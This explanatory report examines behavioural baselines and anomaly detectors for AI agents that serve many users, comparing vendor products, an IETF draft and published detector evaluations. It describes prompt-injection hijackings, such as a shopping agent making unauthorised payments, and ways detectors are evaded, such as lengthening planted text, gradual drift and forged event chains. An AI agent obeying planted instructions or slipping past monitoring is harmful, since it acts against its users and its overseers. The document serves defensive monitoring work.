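Exabeam introduced its first analytics for agents in September 2025, through what is now Google Gemini Enterprise, according to Help Net Security's *Exabeam helps teams assess their security posture around AI usage*. A January 2026 release put investigations of AI activity in a single timeline. *What's New in New-Scale April 2026* (Chelmo, 2026) describes a further release with profiles of both users and the agents acting for them, which cover request volume, tools used, outbound communication and other signals.

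Chelmo gives three examples of a deviation. A user who normally types short prompts uploads a large dataset, an agent that writes summaries starts making many calls to outside services, and a programming agent opens code repositories it has never used before. Each example compares a user or an agent with its own past, but none compares what an agent does for one user with what it usually does for that user.

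The company's white paper, Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, uses a different unit for each kind of agent:

| Kind of agent | Examples | Whose behaviour the baseline describes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot | The user's |
| Integrated agent | Claude Code, custom agents | The agent's, across all its credentials |
| Digital worker | Devin, OpenClaw | The agent's, under its own user account |

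For a chatbot, it makes sense to analyse behaviour by user if the log identifies the user. Exabeam reports that ChatGPT's compliance logs include the user's email address, but that the conversation data it collects from Gemini Enterprise doesn't consistently identify the user by default.

One of Exabeam's sample rules flags an abnormal volume of AI requests "for a user or organization", and the choice between the two can determine whether it detects a stolen account. Suppose each of the 400 employees averages five sessions a day with a standard deviation of 2, and a thief with Hannah's password adds 50 sessions in one day. The extra sessions have a z-score of 25 against Hannah's own baseline. If employees vary independently, the standard deviation of the company's total is 2 × √400 = 40, so the same sessions have a z-score of only 1.25 against the company's baseline.

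Another sample rule flags a user's first successful use of an agent's tool. This rule could catch a salesperson's first payroll read if the company assistant has a separate payroll tool. If the assistant reads customer records and payroll with the same tool, the rule would miss that read, because salespeople use the tool every day.

The company assistant would probably count as an integrated agent. Exabeam says these agents often use service accounts and may act for several users, and that it traces activity back to a user when it can establish the connection. If one agent uses an API key for a code repository, a service account for a database and a third identity for email, Exabeam's software treats these as three separate entities unless it has additional information.

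Exabeam is developing software that tags each operation with the agent's identity. It also plans to detect sequences of steps that don't make sense, such as approving a code change without first analysing the code. This wouldn't show whether the person who asked for the approval had a good reason.

Exabeam recommends giving an agent its own user account where possible, because all of Exabeam's existing rules for people then apply to the agent. This suits an agent with a narrow job. In one of Exabeam's examples, an insider reconfigures an agent that handles support tickets so that it sends customer data to an outside address. The agent then queries more records and systems than before, which a comparison with its baseline can reveal. But a single account for the company assistant would combine the work of 400 people, as the receptionists' shared account combined the work of two.

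A baseline usually needs about 14 days of activity, and some rules need 28. Rules that depend on a baseline don't trigger before then. Exabeam acknowledges that this leaves a gap for short-lived agents and uses other rules for them, which provide less coverage.

Exabeam treats most single alerts as weak evidence and opens a case when several occur within a set time and together exceed a risk threshold. For a shared agent, whether a case opens depends on how the software groups the alerts. Suppose 1% of harmless sessions produce a weak alert. If the software groups alerts by agent, the assistant would collect about 20 a day, which might be enough to open a case every day. If it groups them by user, only about two employees in a five-day week would get two or more weak alerts on the same day by chance.

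### Securonix and Microsoft

Securonix calls its version Agent and Entity Behavior Analytics. Hunt's *AEBA* gives the example of an agent that reads a few documents and writes summaries for one team. Over time, the agent develops a regular pattern of repositories, tools and users, and a change in that pattern may deserve investigation.

The list of familiar users would help if somebody outside the team started using the agent, but not with the company assistant, whose familiar users include all 400 employees. Securonix also aims to identify suspicious interactions between people and agents, which could in principle include an unusual request from a familiar user. Hunt doesn't explain how the software would recognise such a request, and he warns that a deviation may reflect a legitimate change in how people use the agent.

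Microsoft's monitoring is part of Entra, its service for managing identities and sign-ins. Microsoft says the system determines a baseline for "an agent's normal activity" and then looks for anomalies. The documentation lists six detections:

| Detection | Reason for the alert |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent doesn't usually use this resource |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual |
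| Failed access attempt | The agent tried to use a resource without authorisation |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent acted for a user already considered risky |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator confirmed a compromise |
| Threat intelligence | The activity matches a known attack pattern |

Only the first two compare the agent with its past behaviour. Both would probably miss a few payroll reads made for a salesperson, because the assistant reads payroll for human resources every day.

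"Sign-in by risky user" is the only detection that uses information about the principal. It could help if a thief had signed in with Hannah's password and Entra had already marked her account as risky. But it doesn't check whether a request is unusual for the person making it, so a curious salesperson whose account isn't marked as risky would not trigger it.

All six detections are offline, meaning Entra produces them after the activity. A thief may therefore have taken the data before the alert appears.

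The response also applies to the whole agent. A company can set a policy that blocks agents with a high risk level. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* rates the effect on users as low, because the policy blocks only agents that behave abnormally. But blocking the company assistant would interrupt the work of 400 people because of one person's session.

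False alarms raise a similar problem. When an analyst marks an alert as safe, the system learns not to flag similar activity. If a legitimate audit triggered the alert, the system could become less likely to flag a salesperson who opens the same accounts, unless it also takes the principal into account.

### A proposed common format

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format that would let different products exchange records, baselines and alerts about agents. It is separate from Securonix's product, which uses the same abbreviation. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the IETF, and not an adopted standard. Its only author works for CyberSecAI Ltd, and the IETF lists the first version, from April 2026, as an individual submission.

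The second version is dated 26 August 2026 and expires on 27 February 2027. It appears to change only the dates and the author's email address. An appendix that should define the exact format of a baseline record is still empty, with a note that it was omitted from the first draft.

An event in this format describes one action by an agent. The main parts of an event for Hannah's request to open file 4417 might look like this:

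```json
{
  "agentId": "agent:company-assistant",
  "hostRuntimeId": "host:office-1",
  "ts": 1791000000,
  "seq": 20417,
  "prevHash": "3f4a8b2c...",
  "type": "tool.call",
  "category": "tool",
  "payload": {
    "toolName": "personnel_read",
    "toolArgs": { "file": "4417" },
    "outcome": "allowed"
  }
}
```

None of the ten mandatory fields names the principal. If Sam asked for the same file and the assistant opened it with its own permissions, the event for his request would differ only in its identifier, time, sequence number and link to the previous event. A company could add the principal's name to the payload, whose contents depend on the type of event, but another company's software wouldn't necessarily find it there. The draft has a category for delegation, but it covers authority that one agent gives another.

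The draft has no mandatory fields for the task or the session either. This is a problem for its own minimal baseline, which includes the average cost of a task. Software can't calculate that average without knowing which events belong to which task.

### Signatures, baselines and scores in the draft

The agent, or the software that runs it, signs every event. Each event includes a sequence number and a hash of the agent's previous event. If somebody deletes event 20,418 from the log, the hash in event 20,419 will no longer match the event before it. The chain protects events only after the software has signed them, so an attacker who controls that software could leave out an action and give its number to the next event, and the chain would look complete.

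Sharif requires two baselines for each agent or peer group. The short one covers a recommended 24 hours and the long one 90 days, and a large difference between them is itself a warning sign. Comparing them is meant to catch an attacker who changes an agent's behaviour gradually. If activity grows by 1% a day for 90 days, the last day is only 1% above the day before but about 50% above the 90-day average.

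The method is much weaker when only one of 400 principals causes the change. Suppose a thief raises a salesperson's reads by 1% a day, from 50 records a day to about 122 after three months. The assistant reads about 58,000 records a day in total, so the thief has added only about 0.1%. A separate baseline for the salesperson would show the full increase.

The draft deals more directly with agent updates by requiring the software to record a signed deployment event whenever somebody changes the agent's code or model. A sudden change in behaviour without such an event is suspicious. If an event was recorded, the update is a likely explanation for thousands of unusual sessions, but the detector still lacks a description of how the new version should behave. An attacker who hid malicious code in an approved update would also have a deployment event.

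The draft's peer groups consist of agents rather than people. A recognised authority signs each group's membership list so that an agent can't claim to belong to a group with a more permissive baseline. Organisations can also exchange signed baselines, so an agent can keep its history when it moves to another company's systems. But even a large group of office assistants would show only how such assistants normally behave, which doesn't establish what this one should do for Hannah.

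The detector gives each event a deviation score between 0 and 1. The score combines four comparisons:

- the current rate of events with the usual rate
- the category of the event with the usual mix
- the choice of tool with the agent's usual choices
- the event with the peer group's baseline

Each product uses its own weights, so a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. If two different people asked an agent to read payroll data in quick succession, and the reads were otherwise identical, all four comparisons would give nearly the same result for both.

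Sharif illustrates the method with a shopping agent that makes about eight calls a minute and usually pays around $40. After a prompt injection, it attempts 15 payments of $5,000 in 30 seconds, to a new recipient and through a payment system it rarely uses. This attack is unusual in almost every way the detector measures. If the agent instead sent the new recipient a single $40 payment through its usual system, only the recipient would be unusual. The draft includes no experiments, and Sharif acknowledges that the method can't detect malicious behaviour that always stays within the baseline.

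### Principal or task?

| System | Takes account of the principal | Takes account of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Exabeam, chatbots | Yes, if the log names the user | No |
| Exabeam, integrated agents | Only when it can trace the user | Checks the usual workflow |
| Exabeam, digital workers | No, the agent is the user | No |
| Securonix | Knows the agent's usual users | Not described |
| Microsoft | Only through the user's risk status | No |
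| AEBA draft | No | No |

None of these descriptions includes a baseline for each pair of agent and principal, though Exabeam's profiles of users and the agents acting for them come closest. They also don't include a comparison of the principal's request with the steps the agent took, which some of the research systems make. Exabeam's workflow check comes closest to this, but it is based on what the agent usually does, not on the current request.

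A company can partly make up for this by combining tools. In Microsoft's "on-behalf-of" arrangement, an agent accesses data with the user's own identity and permissions. Software that already keeps baselines for users could then compare the agent's access with Hannah's history and her department's. The log must still distinguish the agent's actions from hers.

### How many companies keep baselines for agents?

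The Abnormal AI survey covered 525 security professionals, all at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, as IT Brew reports. Nearly half rated their organisations not at all effective at baselines for agents, while about two in five rated them very or extremely effective. Abnormal AI sells behavioural detection, so it benefits if security teams believe they have a problem with agents. One of its products keeps a baseline "for each tool and agent", according to Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI extends behavioral security to identities, AI systems, and insider threats* (2026). Another connects agents to the identities and permissions they use and monitors them for unexpected activity, according to Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI brings governance, cloud security, and threat investigation into one suite* (2026).

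Few respondents chose a rating between the two extremes, possibly because only about half of the organisations keep baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. Respondents without agent baselines may have answered "not at all effective". The reported figures don't show whether organisations with agent baselines keep one for each agent or one for each person the agent serves.

Help Net Security reports that about 72% of respondents in the same survey said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. The figure may be high despite the poor ratings for agents because non-human identities also include service accounts, whose fixed routines are easier to describe.

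Patricia Titus, an Abnormal AI executive, told IT Brew that many companies don't have a good inventory of their agents. She recommends making somebody responsible for each agent, who would help define its normal behaviour. For the company assistant, that person would need help from every department that uses it, because an audit manager knows which audit requests are normal but may not know what is normal for sales.

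Alerts also take time to resolve. Just over half of the respondents said their organisations typically need at least four hours after detecting an anomaly to finish investigating it and making any repairs. That figure covers anomalies of every kind, and much of the time may be spent waiting. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the assistant would produce 20 false alerts a day. Even if an analyst spent only one hour on each, they would keep two and a half people busy full-time.

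## How can one tell whether such a detector works?

Misuse is rare, so an analyst who spends a day on 20 false alerts usually won't also find the several cases of misuse that could justify the time. This problem doesn't show up in most published tests, because bad sessions are common in their data.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose the assistant handles 20,000 sessions every ten days, and one of them is bad. A detector that finds 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise an average of 0.9 true alerts and 200 false ones in that time. Its precision would be 0.9/200.9, or about 0.45%, so an analyst would have to read more than 220 alerts on average to find one bad session.

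In general, Bayes' rule gives

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of sessions that are bad, d is the share of bad sessions the detector finds, and f is the false positive rate. For half of the alerts to be true, f must fall to about 0.9/20,000, or 0.0045%, which means one false alert every 11 days. Finding more of the bad sessions hardly helps. A detector that found all of them, with the same 1% false positive rate, would still have a precision of only 0.5%.

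People tend to overlook this because they judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare its target is. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. If a medical test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the argument to a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be true, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag no more than one record in 100,000. The anomaly detectors for which Axelsson found test results had false alarm rates at least ten times that high.

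A precision of one half may be a lenient target. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. A company might accept more false alarms if each alert took only a minute to check.

It also matters whether the false-positive rate is measured per tool call or per session. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of tool calls would raise 200 false alerts a day on the assistant's 20,000 daily calls. If false alerts were independent across the calls in a session, the detector would flag about 10% of harmless sessions.

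Showing that a false positive rate is low enough takes a lot of data. If a detector flags none of n harmless sessions, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. To establish a rate below 0.0045%, testers would need about 67,000 harmless sessions with no false alerts, which is 33 working days of the assistant's traffic.

### Published results at a realistic rate

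*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for agents. In test sets that mixed good and bad sessions, 16% to 86% of sessions were bad, and no evaluation varied that share.

The researchers then tested several detectors on sessions in which planted instructions had hijacked the agent. One, a simple statistical model of tool counts and general behaviour, had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, which is 400 times the rate in the assistant example, this detector would raise 12 false alerts for every true one.

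The choice of harmless sessions also made a large difference. The same model flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions whose content resembled an attack. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. A test for the company assistant should therefore include cases like Dana's payroll reads, which are unusual but legitimate.

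One very high false positive rate comes from a study with a large training set and a very small test. Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, wanted to detect sequences of steps that look harmless one at a time but form an attack together. The study worked as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 35,026 synthetic traces from templates. They included attacks divided among several agents, gradual increases in an agent's permissions, and breaches of privacy law.
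2. Del Rosario combined the traces with 45,825 examples from public datasets and used them to train a security model with eight billion parameters.
3. Two further rounds of training added 141 examples on subjects the model had got wrong.
4. The model answered 70 multiple-choice questions about security and then classified 30 traces, half of them malicious, as benign, suspicious or malicious.

The model's score on the questions rose from 43% before training to 74% after, but it did badly on the traces. It called 9 of the 15 malicious traces malicious. Of the 15 harmless ones, it called 10 malicious, which gives the reported false positive rate of 66.7%, and the other five suspicious. In one harmless trace, an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, as an office assistant might do dozens of times a day, and the model took this for data theft.

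Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90% of which was about attacks, so the model learned to treat almost any series of steps as a threat. Telling the model that most business workflows are harmless, and showing it an example, changed none of the totals. Del Rosario concludes that the model is suitable only for alerts that a person reviews, not for automatic blocking. The test used only 15 harmless traces, so the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 88%, but even 38% would make the model useless for the company assistant.

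These are the results that four detectors would give on the assistant's 2,000 daily sessions, if their published rates carried over:

| Detector | Bad sessions found | Harmless sessions flagged | False alerts a day | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence network, Abbasi and colleagues | 68% | 4.5% | 90 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Decision trees, Zavrak | 93% | 7.1% | 142 | 1 in 1,500 |
| AlignmentCheck, Abbasi and colleagues | 85% | 22% | 442 | 1 in 5,200 |
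| Trained language model, Del Rosario | 60% | 67% | 1,333 | 1 in 22,000 |

AlignmentCheck is a published monitor that uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Even the lowest false positive rate in the table is 1,000 times too high for half of the alerts to be correct.

One detector in the study by Abbasi and colleagues seemed to do much better. It read the full text of every step and flagged none of 825 harmless sessions. By the calculation above, its true false positive rate could still be 0.4%, or eight false alerts a day.

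### New tools and new benchmarks

That detector's success also had little to do with hijacking. In the benchmark, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless training sessions and 5% of attacked ones, because the software that generated the data used a different template for each kind. When Abbasi and colleagues tried the detector on AgentDojo, another collection of agent sessions, its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. The other detectors they had trained on the first benchmark scored between 0.47 and 0.52. AlignmentCheck, which they had not trained on either benchmark, scored 0.93.

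Detectors also failed when the agent's tools were new to them. To simulate new tools, the researchers hid the names of more and more tools. With all of the names hidden, the sequence network's false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Simply replacing a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%. A company that often adds tools to its assistant should ask whether a vendor has tested its detector on unfamiliar tools.

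An attacker could also exploit such weaknesses. Some detectors relied heavily on the length of the tools' responses, which an attacker can change by planting text in a document. The simple statistical model found 77% of attacks, but only 3% when the planted text was made longer. The researchers did not check whether the longer text would still have fooled the agent.

### A fair test for a shared agent

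None of these tests measures whether a detector can tell principals apart. A test that does must identify the principal in every session, and should include pairs of sessions that differ only in the principal, such as Hannah's and Sam's requests for file 4417. A detector that ignores the principal can only guess which session in a pair is bad, so accuracy reliably above 50% on these pairs comes from information about the principal.

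The test should include some principals and tasks that are not in the training data, since Zavrak found that detectors can score well by recognising familiar tasks. New tasks alone may not be enough. Abbasi and colleagues found that withholding tasks from training made little difference in their data, because the new tasks used the same tools as the old ones.

The agent should also switch to a new model version partway through the test. Testers can then report how far the false positive rate rises and how many days it takes to come back down. They need sessions with misuse from before and after the switch, because a company that raises its threshold to cope with an update will miss more misuse until it lowers the threshold again.

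A single false positive rate for the whole company can be misleading. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the 1,800 daily sales sessions and 9.1% of the 200 audit sessions. Its overall rate is 1%, but 18 of the 20 daily false alerts concern auditors. Each of the 40 auditors would set off an alert about every two days, and each salesperson about every 200 days. Auditors would repeatedly come under suspicion for doing their jobs, and analysts would learn to ignore alerts about them.

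Testers should therefore report false alerts and missed misuse separately for each group of principals. This takes time for small groups. A team of five makes 25 requests a day, so it would take 12 working days without a false alert to show that the team's rate is below 1%.

A test should also last long enough to include attacks that develop slowly. For example, text planted in an agent's memory may have no effect until a session weeks later. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers 116 papers up to April 2026, none of the benchmarks it reviewed tests threats that build up across sessions. One person classified all the papers, so another reader might have classified some differently.

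### What public datasets lack

No public dataset appears to meet all of these requirements. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari, 2026) describes the benchmark on which Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors. The benchmark labels each of its 71,024 steps as benign, hijacked, an injection point or a failed injection. Its sessions include a user's name and company, but no label marks requests that were improper because of who made them.

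Other datasets have different strengths:

| Dataset | Contents | Main gap for a shared agent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDrift | 12,536 synthetic sessions in five fields, including harmless ones that resemble attacks | All attacks are injections |
| Agent-Sentry Bench | 5,380 sessions from seven agents, with 757 different tasks | All attacks are injections |
| Nemotron-AIQ | 10,796 sessions, with and without defences | One agent with one workflow |
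| TraceAegis | Sessions from a medical and a purchasing agent | Two fixed workflows |
| LEGION | Simulated employees with a baseline for each role | The employees are people, not agents |

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) is useful for testing different wordings of a request, because it adds 3,734 paraphrases to its tasks. Nemotron-AIQ, described in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), would help to show how much one agent varies at one job, because it records an NVIDIA agent writing research reports. Liu and colleagues built the TraceAegis data to include longer sequences of tool calls than earlier benchmarks do.

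*LEGION* (2026) comes closest to testing whether an action is right for one person and wrong for another. Its compliance analysts open many files at a time as part of their job, which can look like theft, so an investigator has to consider who is acting as well as what they did. Researchers have also used simulated requests to test how well models handle several users. These requests could supply test cases for a detector, because they include authorised and unauthorised people asking for the same information.

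The experiment that comes closest to testing a shared agent is in Shavit's (2026) *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*. Shavit invented 12 principals, each with a typical pace and mix of email, calendar and file tasks, and assembled their sessions from AgentDojo tasks. In some test sessions, another person took over partway through. In others, the principal's mix of tasks changed gradually, or a planted instruction hijacked the agent.

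A detector built from each principal's earlier sessions looked for unusual tools, arguments and timing. A separate task check compared each tool call with a plan that a language model had written from the request. With thresholds that flagged 5% of harmless calls, they found these shares of the bad calls:

| Kind of misuse | Principal's baseline | Task check |
|---|---|---|
| Another person takes over | 24% | 5% |
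| Gradual change | 13% | 5% |
| Hijacked by planted text | 7% | 76% |

The task check did no better than chance when another person took over, because the calls fitted that person's requests. The baseline did somewhat better on takeovers but barely detected the hijackings. These results support using the two checks for different kinds of misuse. Combining them into one score didn't work well. When Shavit added the task check's results to the baseline, the share of takeover calls detected fell from 24% to 20%.

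The baseline may catch more takeovers than the 24% suggests, since each takeover lasted about 25 calls and a single alert might be enough. But flagging 5% of harmless calls would produce 1,000 false alerts a day for the company assistant. The principals also had the same permissions and differed only in their habits. All 12 had earlier sessions in the training data, and the agent's model never changed. Shavit offers the scripts on request instead of publishing them.

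A company can build a better test from its own logs. It could copy some real human resources sessions, change the principal to a salesperson, and check whether the detector flags the copies. Somebody would have to remove any copies that would be legitimate for a salesperson. They would also have to change any names in the text, or the detector might learn to look for mismatched names, much as the detector that read every step learned to look for "2026". With 100 such sessions, a measured detection rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The company should measure the false positive rate on ordinary traffic.

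However well a detector does in tests, comparing behaviour with a baseline will not reveal misuse that resembles a principal's normal work. It will also miss changes so slow that the baseline adjusts to them, as happened in a simulation in *From Admission to Invariants* (2026).

### Stopping a session, a principal or the agent

When an alert comes, the company has to decide how much to shut down. Suspending the assistant stops it for all 400 employees, who would lose about 1,000 sessions during a four-hour investigation. Just over half of the organisations in the Abnormal AI survey take at least that long to investigate. If the company instead withdraws one person's delegation, so that the assistant can no longer act for them, that person loses two or three sessions in the same time, and if it stops a single session, only that session is lost.

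A response is worth its cost if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the alert is true, H is the harm the response would prevent, and C is the cost of the interruption. Suppose a leak would do as much harm as interrupting 5,000 sessions, and any of the three responses would prevent it:

| Response | Sessions interrupted | Worth it if the chance of misuse exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the session | 1 | 0.02% |
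| Withdraw the delegation for four hours | 2.5 | 0.05% |
| Suspend the agent for four hours | 1,000 | 20% |

At a precision of 0.45%, a single alert would justify stopping the session but not suspending the agent. With 20 false alerts a day, each employee would lose a session about once a month. Withdrawing a delegation also passes the test on these figures, but they leave out the harm of treating an innocent employee as a suspect. It would be sensible to phone the employee first, and the call would reach the real Hannah even if a thief were using her account.

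A little more evidence can change the decision. A second, independent sign of misuse with the same error rates as the first raises the chance of misuse from 0.45% to 29%, and a third such sign raises it to 97%. Two alerts about the same large file download are not independent, so they provide little more evidence than one.

The kind of evidence matters as much as its strength, because each response prevents different harm:

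- If the assistant's steps don't fit the request, the likely cause is planted text. The company should stop the session and block the document, since the next employee who opens it may have the same problem. Withdrawing the delegation would punish the victim.
- If the steps fit the request but the request is unusual for the principal, a thief may be using the account, or the principal may be dishonest. Stopping one session achieves little because the person can start another, so the company should withdraw the delegation once the evidence is strong enough. A stolen password also needs resetting, or the thief can go on without the assistant.
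- If the same fault affects many principals, or the personnel system records calls that match no session in the assistant's own log, the cause may be a bad update or a theft of the assistant's key. The company should then suspend the agent, and either return to the previous version or replace the key.

These options depend on how the assistant gets its access. If it uses its own account for everything, the company has no delegation to withdraw and can only block the user inside the assistant's software or suspend the whole agent. If it uses delegated tokens, the authorisation server can refuse to issue any more for Hannah, but tokens it has already issued may work until they expire, so withdrawal is more effective when tokens have short lifetimes.

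The assistant can also pause before a risky step instead of stopping the whole session. Shavit tested this by replaying old AgentDojo sessions. The strictest version of the task check reduced the success rate of attacks from 46% to 3%, but it flagged 40% of harmless tasks and would have blocked 31%. A lighter version checked only writes and outside requests, not lookups of the user's own data, and didn't enforce the order of steps. It would have blocked 9% of harmless tasks, while 4% of attacks still reached a harmful step.

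For the company assistant, 9% would still mean about 180 blocked sessions a day. The benefit for current agents is also unclear, because the replayed sessions came from GPT-4o, and the newer GPT-5.2 followed none of 20 planted instructions when Shavit tried the same attack on it. The lighter check also assumes that reading does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. This is often true of planted text, but if a curious salesperson asks for a colleague's salary, showing the answer is already harmful.
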